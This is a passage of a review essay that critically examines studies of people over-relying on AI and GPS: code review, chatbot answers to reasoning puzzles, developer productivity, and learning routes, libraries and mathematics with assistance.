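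Experienced developers describe similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 people who used coding agents in their jobs, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers found agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, they also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. However, the developers also set limits before giving the agent a task, worked out the plan with it and watched it as it ran, so a study limited to how people read the finished change would miss some of their checking. The interviews do not show how many errors got through.

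### What makes reviewers look more closely

People interviewed before the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment said that an obvious mistake could jolt them into checking. One had caught an AI inventing a reference and said that this "snapped me out of it". The experiment only weakly supports this idea. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful, but that the effect wore off after a single success.

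That explanation does not fully account for the second group's result. They should have returned to the usual rate, but they did far worse than participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure, who fixed 39%. However, the one-in-11 result comes from only six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. The 50% rate straight after a failure is also not far above 39%.

Seeing their own results may have helped participants more. Halfway through, they learned how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before that and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but they more often checked for the right problem and were better at interpreting what they found. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Everyone received their results,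 though, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code is a simpler measure. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested it by tracking the eyes of 32 software professionals from 20 organisations as each reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and varied the labelled passages between participants. Any difference in how people read a passage therefore came from the label, not the code.

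Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled code. They spent about five more seconds (a third longer) on one six-line passage and about 15 more seconds (60% longer) on a 25-line passage. But the label did not change how far their eyes jumped from one resting point to the next. Khojah and colleagues take short jumps as a sign of detailed reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough, although many reviewers said they had been.

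That conclusion depends on the measure. A reviewer who stares at a difficult condition for ten seconds may be thinking hard about it without moving their eyes any differently. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. They planted faults in the files but did not count how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped reviewers find them. The label also included the instruction supposedly given to the AI. Of the 32 reviewers, 14 used it, and some went back and forth between the instruction and the code, which may account for part of the extra time.

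*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers, because they can take in the full file, its history and all the tests together, and never get tired. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code with known bugs. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. The models had checked the code against its author's claims, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty checked one GPS position against another.

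Language models that audit code can also rely too heavily on another tool's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that when an analysis program wrongly reported that a safety check was present, the models' detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms from the program never significantly lowered the models' accuracy.

### Misjudging how much a tool helps

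Experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time, even after using it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed, on average, that AI had made them roughly a fifth faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

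The slowdown does not describe current tools. In a later experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers:

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

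Both later intervals are consistent with no change, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but METR considers the data too unreliable to show by how much.

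*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the later data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be much quicker with AI. They made these predictions before they knew whether they could use it. People can therefore misjudge how much a tool helps on average and still have some idea of where it helps.

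People's estimates of their own speedup from AI have grown since. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because people take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an elaborate dashboard that would once have taken a week, although the project hardly needed one. METR staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

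METR timed the tasks but did not count the wrong answers that developers accepted, so these figures do not measure over-reliance directly. They are still a reason for caution about surveys on AI at work. Experienced developers misjudged their own speed by 40 percentage points on tasks they had just finished, and they may be no better at judging how carefully they review code.

### Following a chatbot on reasoning problems

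People who aren't programmers also accept wrong answers from AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested members of the public on short reasoning problems and introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The three experiments and an extra online sample involved 1,372 people.

Participants had seven problems to solve, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example of the type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants with AI could ask a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half of the problems and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each time with a short explanation.

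In the first experiment, 359 people took part in person at a university laboratory, and 238 of them could use the chatbot. Those 238 consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Their average confidence in their answers was 77%, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot.

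The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without AI got 45.8% of the problems right. When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% right, which is 14.3 points lower. That average includes problems on which they never asked the chatbot. If it made no difference to those, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where they did ask, so only about a third of the wrong answers they took from it were mistakes they would not have made alone.

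Unlike many of the medical experiments, this one had a group without AI, so the chatbot's break-even error rate can be calculated. Its right answers raised accuracy by 25.2 points (G) and its wrong answers lowered it by 14.3 (H), so it could be wrong up to 64% of the time, or G / (G + H), before it did more harm than good. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people got about 51% of the problems right, five points more than people without one.

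The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per problem. This lowered accuracy with and without AI, but there was no reliable sign that it changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether pay and feedback would help people reject wrong answers. One group received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they had not simply become more distrustful of the chatbot.

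Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender without ending it. The accuracy figures make the improvement look less specific to AI:

| Correct answers in the third experiment | Without AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback helped people at least as much when they had no chatbot. People given pay and feedback may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they were working harder and could solve more of the problems themselves. Compared with working alone, wrong chatbot answers lowered scores by about 12 points in the unpaid group and 19 in the paid group. By the same calculation as before, the unpaid group would do better without the chatbot if it was wrong on more than 69% of problems, and the paid group if it was wrong on more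 than 47%. These estimates are rough because each person answered only one problem without AI, but they suggest that motivated people benefit less from a poor assistant and are harmed more by its mistakes.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Money gives people a reason to think, whereas feedback also teaches them that the chatbot is often wrong. An employer who wanted the same improvement would not know which to provide.

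Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking. They give GPS navigation as an example of offloading. Their data separate the two less clearly. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the researchers counted surrender if the person gave its answer, and offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly. By that measure, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. But someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. And although the paper classes GPS navigation as offloading, a driver who obeys every instruction without looking at the road signs seems to fit the definition of surrender.

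### Paid volunteers and professionals

All the participants in the third experiment, and most of those in the second, came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They may want to finish quickly, and they lose little or nothing by answering wrongly. The online setting cannot be the main cause of the results, since people in the laboratory followed the chatbot just as readily. But small payments and immediate feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. Programmers responsible for a payment system have far more than 20 cents at stake if it is faulty, so they may reject wrong answers more often than these participants did.

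Professionals seldom get such quick feedback, however. A programmer can learn of an error within seconds from a failing test, but a security flaw may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. If the feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment had more effect than the money, professionals might check carefully for the errors that tests reveal but remain poor at noticing the others.

Professionals also know their subject and have better ways to check answers. The volunteers faced unfamiliar puzzles designed to mislead them, and the chatbot gave the answer that the puzzle made tempting. A programmer who knows the billing system may see at once that the agent has left out refunds. But no company would keep an assistant that was wrong half the time, so professionals mostly use tools that are usually right and get fewer reminders to check.

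For these reasons, the 80% rate at which volunteers followed wrong answers is a poor estimate for programmers or doctors, and it could be too high or too low. The 747 pilots' response to the false fire warning suggests that experts can also defer to a tool that is wrong. To find the rate for working programmers, researchers would have to plant rare errors in an agent's changes to real projects and count how many the developers approved, while keeping the faulty code from reaching customers.

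## What people do not learn while the tool leads

What people fail to learn is harder to notice than a wrong answer, because the task still goes well. A programmer who accepts flawless code from an AI assistant makes no mistake, but may learn little about how the code works.

### What a driver no longer has to notice

To find the way alone, a driver has to recognise landmarks, remember the order of turns, and know roughly where places are in relation to one another. Psychologists call the last of these a cognitive map, which lets people work out a detour or shortcut they have never taken.

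Suppose a driver without a phone plans to turn left at a church and then right at the station. The driver has to look out for the church, remember to turn there, and keep track of the car's new direction. Each step uses memory and adds to it. A driver with turn-by-turn guidance only has to match "turn left in 200 metres" to the next junction. That doesn't require the church, so the driver has little reason to notice it and no reason to connect it with a left turn.

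*Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on maps that rotate to keep the direction of travel at the top. People follow routes more accurately with these maps because they don't have to turn the map in their heads. But the same street points a different way on the screen after every turn, which makes it harder to form a cognitive map.

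Researchers offer two main explanations for why guided travellers learn less. One is that they look at the device instead of the street, and the other is that they make no decisions about the route. The difference matters to designers because spoken directions should solve the problem if the screen causes it, but will help only a little if people learn by making decisions.

### Guided and unguided travellers

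In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues compared people who found their way on foot with a GPS device, with a paper map or after direct experience of the route. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also drew less accurate sketch maps than the people with direct experience. *Towards neuroadaptive navigation assistance to reduce spatial de-skilling* (Fabrikant, 2024) cites the experiment as evidence that relying on navigation technology is beginning to limit people's spatial abilities. But the experiment measured what people learned about particular routes, not whether their general spatial abilities had declined.

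Hejtmánek and colleagues (2018) tracked people's eyes as they moved through a virtual town with a GPS-like map. *Multisensory GPS impact on spatial representation* (Seminati, Hadnett-Hunter and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hejtmánek's team linked poor knowledge of the town to the attention people gave the device, not to differences in navigation skill. This supports the first explanation, although some people may have looked at the map more because they found the town confusing.

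In an experiment by Seminati and colleagues, 34 people wore a headset and travelled through a virtual city. Depending on the route, they had guidance from a voice, a screen, both or neither. After each route, they had to drive unaided to a landmark they had passed. They got closer to it after using the voice and screen together than after using the screen alone or having no guidance.

The experiment compared driving with GPS guidance to riding as a passenger. On the routes without guidance, the car drove itself, and participants could look at the streets but did not steer or choose any turns. The results therefore do not show that GPS helps people learn a city better than finding their own way. They do suggest that having time to look around is not enough to learn a route well.

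Liu, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Navigating by Design*, compared types of guidance in a driving simulator. Seventy-five students drove a virtual route of about 8 kilometres twice, guided by a voice, a screen or both, and then had to drive it from memory. Students who had only heard a voice remembered the turns and the order of places better than the others, but did not recognise scenes from the route any better. This fits the idea that screens distract people. But every student had guidance while learning the route, so the experiment does not show how much those who only heard a voice still failed to learn.

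### Directions that mention landmarks

Guidance can also point out what a driver would otherwise ignore. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017) tested this in a driving simulator in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*. One group heard ordinary directions, such as "Please turn right at the next intersection." A second group heard the name of a landmark and what people do there, as in "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." A third group heard directions that mentioned something each driver liked, such as a favourite film showing at a cinema.

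The drive had seven turns and took about eight minutes. Afterwards, the researchers showed the drivers pictures of landmarks and had them turn the steering wheel in the direction they had taken at each one. The drivers then drove the route again without directions and finally drew a map of it. Both groups that had heard about landmarks did better than the ordinary group on all three tests and drove equally well during the guided trip.

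Gramann and colleagues explain this with the theory that people remember things better when they think about their meaning. A driver who hears that the building on the corner is a concert hall connects it with concerts, and then with a right turn. The driver still makes no decisions about the route, so people can learn more about a route without planning any of it.

Nobody in this experiment drove without guidance, so it does not show whether landmark directions make up for everything a guided driver fails to learn. The final groups were small, with 17, 16 and 13 people, after some dropped out with simulator sickness and the researchers excluded a few others. The tests covered the order of places and the turns between them, but not whether drivers could find a shortcut, which would require a cognitive map.

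Adding more and more landmarks to a map does not seem to help people learn. Fabrikant describes a virtual reality experiment in which people learned no more from a phone map showing seven landmarks than from one showing three or five, although seven took more mental effort. In another study, members of the Swiss armed forces generally learned more when they looked at their surroundings, whichever style of landmark the map used. Landmarks on a screen may therefore help mainly when they get people to look at their surroundings.

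### Previewing the route

Many people who walk with a navigation app look at the route on the map and check it from time to time, without starting turn-by-turn guidance. In a survey by Savino and colleagues, 44% of 222 people who used navigation apps on foot preferred this "route preview" to turn-by-turn guidance, and 76% preferred it in familiar areas. They might learn more than people who follow turn-by-turn guidance, because they have to read the map and decide when to turn.

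Savino and colleagues had 195 students in Melbourne each walk a route of about 1.5 kilometres with Google Maps, using either route preview or turn-by-turn guidance. A fellow student followed, counting wrong turns and glances at the phone. The walkers sketched the route from memory immediately afterwards.

| Average result | Route preview | Turn-by-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation errors | 1.05 | 1.27 |
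| Glances at the phone | 13.08 | 13.01 |
| Turns sketched correctly | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Changes of direction sketched correctly | 84.4% | 81.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The paper nevertheless describes route preview as having "cognitive engagement benefits", which the experiment did not measure.

The result is weak evidence that the two methods teach people equally well. The researchers calculated that they had enough participants to detect a large difference, but would have needed 368 to detect a medium one and 3,290 to detect a small one. Most walkers also did so well on the sketch that neither group had much room to do better. About three in ten already knew the route at least fairly well.

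The two groups' experiences may also have been too similar. People using route preview looked at their phones about 13 times, as often as those with turn-by-turn guidance, and each time they could see their own position on the map. Someone who studies a map, puts the phone away and relies on memory has to do much more. Sketching the route is also a limited test, because a person can remember every turn and still not know which direction the campus is in.

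### Learning a programming library

Programmers often have to learn new libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less about a new library when an AI helps them. The 52 developers in their main experiment used the programming language Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

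The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. All of them could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group learned less on average, scoring 4.15 points lower out of 27, and was not significantly faster. The score gap is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives 17%. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without in its text, but about 50% and 65% in its chart.

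Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and identified six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
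| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI. The two people with the highest average had the assistant write their code and then asked about it, so asking for code did not always go with a low score. Retyping the code instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

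Asking for explanations may not have caused the higher scores, because people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more interested or better prepared. With only two to seven people in each group, one unusually good programmer could also change an average a lot. Only the overall comparison between people with and without the assistant was randomized. Even in that comparison, six people without AI and three with it had full marks on an earlier test of related concepts, which might explain a little of the gap.

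The developers without AI may have learned partly from their mistakes. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python gives a warning if a programmer starts a Trio operation but forgets to tell the program to wait for it. To fix this, the programmer has to understand how Trio schedules its work. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging questions, which require people to find and explain errors.

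A driver who takes a wrong turn and has to work out the way back is in a similar position. But errors are useful only if people can learn from them in a reasonable time. In an earlier trial of the experiment, several people without AI struggled with basic Python unrelated to Trio, and only 60% of the group without AI finished in time. Shen and Tamkin added hints on those points to the main experiment, because people learned nothing about the library in the time they lost.

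Junior developers describe a similar loss at work. Most of those interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still asked about business rules and system design, so AI may also free time for questions it cannot answer. The interviews recorded what developers believed about their learning but did not test how much they had learned.

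### Answers and hints in mathematics

School mathematics provides better evidence that the design of an AI tool affects learning, because Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to different designs. Their lessons combined practice problems with an exam. According to the summary in Fan (2026), *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam, which they took without it.

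Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better in practice than students without AI, but their exam results were not detectably different. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both AI groups were learning more.

Fan relates results like these to "desirable difficulties", a term from research on memory. Recalling something, checking it and correcting mistakes make practice feel harder, but often make learning last longer. A tool that does this work improves performance during practice but removes some of what makes practice useful. Fan also points out that a tool's design does not determine how much people think. Experimenters can randomly assign students a tool that offers hints, but they cannot control whether the students think about the hints.

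In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also studied whether people give up sooner after using AI. In the first of three online experiments, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

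Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three problems (57% compared with 74%) and skipped more (20% compared with 11%). But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could reach three by copying its answers, even if they could not do fractions. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so the groups were no longer comparable.

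In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used three problems that everyone did alone beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The third experiment used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

| Final three problems | Solved after AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
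| Third experiment, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

When the groups were comparable, the difference on fractions shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both differences were significant in the reading experiment.

Lower scores after using AI do not necessarily mean that people had learned less. In each experiment, the increase in skipped problems is about half as large as the drop in correct answers. If people could have solved the extra problems they skipped, about half of the drop would be because they were unwilling to try. Adults learned fractions long before the experiment, and ten minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have erased that knowledge. They may have been out of practice, or annoyed that the assistant was no longer available.

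In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. This resembles the results for hints in Bastani's experiment, but here people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI, who had also worked alone. That suggests these 37 were already more capable or more motivated, although the groups did not differ significantly on the three problems at the start. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

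### Detecting false news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, tested whether conversations with a chatbot teach people to recognise false news. It followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items by themselves.

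People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item than before, but the improvement did not carry over to new items. In the tests that followed the conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was on fake items.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* compares this with GPS weakening people's navigation skills. The researchers measured the 15-point drop between a test taken just after the first conversation and one taken just after the last, but the article describes it as a decline from before the study started. The tests at the start of each session are a better guide to what people had retained from earlier sessions. On those tests, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall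 to a 1.7-point rise).

The study shows that repeated conversations did not make people noticeably better at judging news alone. Because it had no group without a chatbot, it does not show that the chatbot kept people from learning or made them worse. They might have done worse by the third session because they were bored or the last pictures were harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness could explain part of the drop, and that a group without AI would have helped to identify the cause.

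When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards, though slightly worse during the conversation. MIT News presents this as a reason for AI to "ask" instead of "tell", but guiding questions were even more strongly associated with accuracy before the conversations (a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.29 afterwards). Perhaps people had learned from questions in earlier sessions, or the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. To find out, an experiment would have to assign the questions at random, as Bastani and colleagues did with hints.

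### How long the effects last

All of these studies measured learning soon after people used the tool:

| Study | Time with the tool | Delay before the test | What people did without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramann and colleagues | One drive of about 8 minutes | Minutes | Recognised landmarks, repeated the drive, drew a map |
| Savino and colleagues | One walk of about 1.5 km | None | Sketched the route |
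| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | None | Took a quiz on the library |
| Liu and colleagues | Most of a session of about 15 minutes | None | Solved three more problems |
| Bastani and colleagues | Several lessons | Same lesson | Took a mathematics exam |
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions over four weeks | None after each conversation, two weeks before the next session | Judged new headlines and pictures |

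An immediate test could make the harm look larger or smaller than it is. If everyone forgets most of a route or a software library within a month, the gap between people who used the tool and people who didn't will shrink. If the people who struggled without it retain more of what they learned, as research on desirable difficulties suggests, the gap could grow.

The few experiments with a longer delay had conflicting results. Fan describes one by André Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. But in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, those who had access to an AI assistant scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it, and most of that gain remained a week later. People who had asked the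 assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had asked it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

AI can also help people learn if they do the work and the AI comments on the result. Fan reports a trial with 968 people in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Unlike in turn-by-turn guidance, the learner makes every decision before the tool responds.

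Records from real platforms cover much longer periods, but make it harder to identify causes. After ChatGPT came out, students on a learning platform that Fan describes spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores on supervised retention tests fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. One would expect this if students were using AI to answer questions and learning less, but other things also changed over those years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer users of a competitive programming site practise in a way consistent with using AI, but could not establish that AI caused the difference.

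### Whether people need what they did not learn

Failing to learn something matters only if a person needs it later. A tourist who follows a phone to a restaurant once, in a city they will never revisit, loses nothing by forgetting the route. Someone who has just moved there may need to know it if the phone's battery runs out, or to recognise a needless detour. The navigation experiments took the guidance away and had people find their way without it, but did not measure how often travellers face that situation.

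School mathematics is different because later lessons build on earlier ones. A student who relies on AI for fractions may be unable to follow algebra, even if AI is always available to do the calculations. People also need to judge news without warning, since nobody asks a chatbot about every headline they see.

Programmers who use AI at work have to find faults in the code it writes. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment would still need to do this even if they never used the Trio library again and could always ask an AI how a library works. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners missed more of the silent defects in an agent's code than advanced programmers did. If working with AI keeps beginners from learning to debug, they will also be worse at catching its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results support the idea that working with AI impedes learning to debug,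 but only for one library and one hour of work. Their experiment did not test whether people who scored lower would miss more faults in AI-written code.

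## Whether years of GPS use weaken the ability to find the way

According to a popular claim, GPS has ruined our sense of direction: years of following its instructions have made people worse at finding their way without a device, even in places they have never seen. This is a more lasting effect than learning little about a route while a phone leads the way, since people can do that and still find their way well elsewhere. To test the claim, researchers have to know how much people have used GPS over the years.

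### Remembering the layout and remembering the turns

Someone walking from a hotel to a museum without a phone might remember that the museum is behind the cathedral, with the river to its left. Psychologists call this a spatial memory strategy, and it gives the walker a cognitive map. The walker might instead use a stimulus-response strategy and remember a list of actions, such as turning left out of the hotel and right at the bakery. This takes little thought, which suits a daily commute, but it doesn't help a walker who leaves the route.

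The two strategies depend on different parts of the brain. Remembering a layout relies on the hippocampus, which people also need to remember events. Remembering turns relies on the caudate nucleus, which also plays a part in habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to one system impairs the kind of learning that relies on it and spares the other. *Research status of visuospatial dysfunction and spatial navigation* (2025) similarly links wayfinding to the hippocampus and route learning largely to the caudate nucleus.

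Turn-by-turn guidance resembles a list of actions. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) therefore asked whether people who use GPS a lot rely more on remembered turns when navigating without it, and whether they are worse at forming cognitive maps. They tested this with two radial mazes on a computer, whose paths lead out from a central platform like the spokes of a wheel. Landmarks such as mountains and trees surround each maze.

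One maze has twelve paths, which the computer shows in six neighbouring pairs. One path in each pair has an object at the end, and people practise until they nearly always choose correctly. They may have learned that the object is a bit to the right of the pyramids, or that they should go left when they see the pyramids. To find out which, the researchers pair each path with its other neighbour. If the object was in the left-hand path of the old pair, that path is now on the right. Someone who learned to go left will choose wrongly, but someone who learned where the object is will still find it. People take this test, called a probe, twice, making four choices each time. The second probe also shows whether they have learned from their mistakes on the first.

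The other maze has eight paths. People collect objects from four of them while barriers block the rest. The barriers then disappear, and people must find the remaining objects without revisiting any paths. They can use the landmarks, or a sequence such as "straight ahead, then skip one on the right". In the probe for this maze, a wall hides the landscape, so people who relied on landmarks should make more errors. Afterwards, people draw a map of the maze and describe how they solved it.

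### The Montreal drivers

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They asked each driver how many hours a week they used GPS and how that had changed over the years, then used the answers to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use. About three years later, 13 of the drivers took the tests again.

The table shows how GPS hours correlated with performance. An asterisk marks the results that the researchers counted as significant.

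| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours between tests and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-path maze, first probe | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Twelve-path maze, second probe | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Twelve-path maze, both probes | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Eight-path maze, errors on the probe | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Eight-path maze, map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Eight-path maze, use of a spatial strategy | −0.20* | −0.27 |
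| Eight-path maze, landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Eight-path maze, landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

Among the 50 drivers, those who had used GPS for more hours tended to draw poorer maps and notice fewer landmarks, but the link was weak. The correlation between GPS hours and map drawing was −0.22, which, when squared, means that GPS hours accounted for about 5% of the differences between drivers in how well they drew maps.

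With only 50 people, even a link of that size is uncertain. The researchers used one-tailed intervals, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. On an ordinary two-tailed test, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the correlations with lifetime hours of GPS use is that large.

Dahmani and Bohbot report 55 correlations in their main table, including those for other measures of GPS use, such as how dependent people felt on it. They mark 16 as significant. Chance alone would produce about three, so it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the 16 results are not separate confirmations, because they come from the same few people and some of the measures overlap, such as each probe and the total for both. The researchers argue that repeatedly resampling the data corrects for testing many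 things at once. Resampling can do that if it treats all the tests together, but not if it produces a separate interval for each correlation.

The eight-path maze also provides less evidence about strategy than it seems to. If heavy GPS users rely less on landmarks, they should make fewer errors than lighter users when the wall hides the landmarks, but the correlation between GPS use and these errors was close to zero. The significant result for strategy on this maze comes from people's own descriptions of how they solved it, which the researchers scored from 0 to 3.

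The most striking figure is the follow-up's correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and the change on the second probe. Its interval runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true link could be very strong or very weak. An effect on memory for layouts should also appear on both probes, but more GPS hours went with worse scores on only the first probe among the 50 drivers, and with a worse change on only the second at the follow-up. The results for map drawing and the number of landmarks used were more consistent, with significant correlations for both measures each time.

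The correlation between GPS use and change in performance could be negative even if nobody got worse. For example, everyone might have done better the second time because they remembered the mazes, but heavy GPS users might have improved less.

### Whether poor navigators use GPS more

People who often get lost have good reason to use GPS, so GPS use could be linked to poorer spatial memory even if it does no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by having drivers rate their own sense of direction on a questionnaire. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did not rate themselves any lower (a correlation of 0.07). The researchers concluded that these drivers had not turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction, and that GPS use had probably caused their poorer spatial memory.

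That argument works only if people's ratings of their own sense of direction reflect the ability that the mazes test, and they hardly did. On the eight-path maze, the ratings did not correlate significantly with any measure. On the twelve-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the probes. A driver could therefore remember layouts poorly, use GPS more for that reason, and still rate their sense of direction as average.

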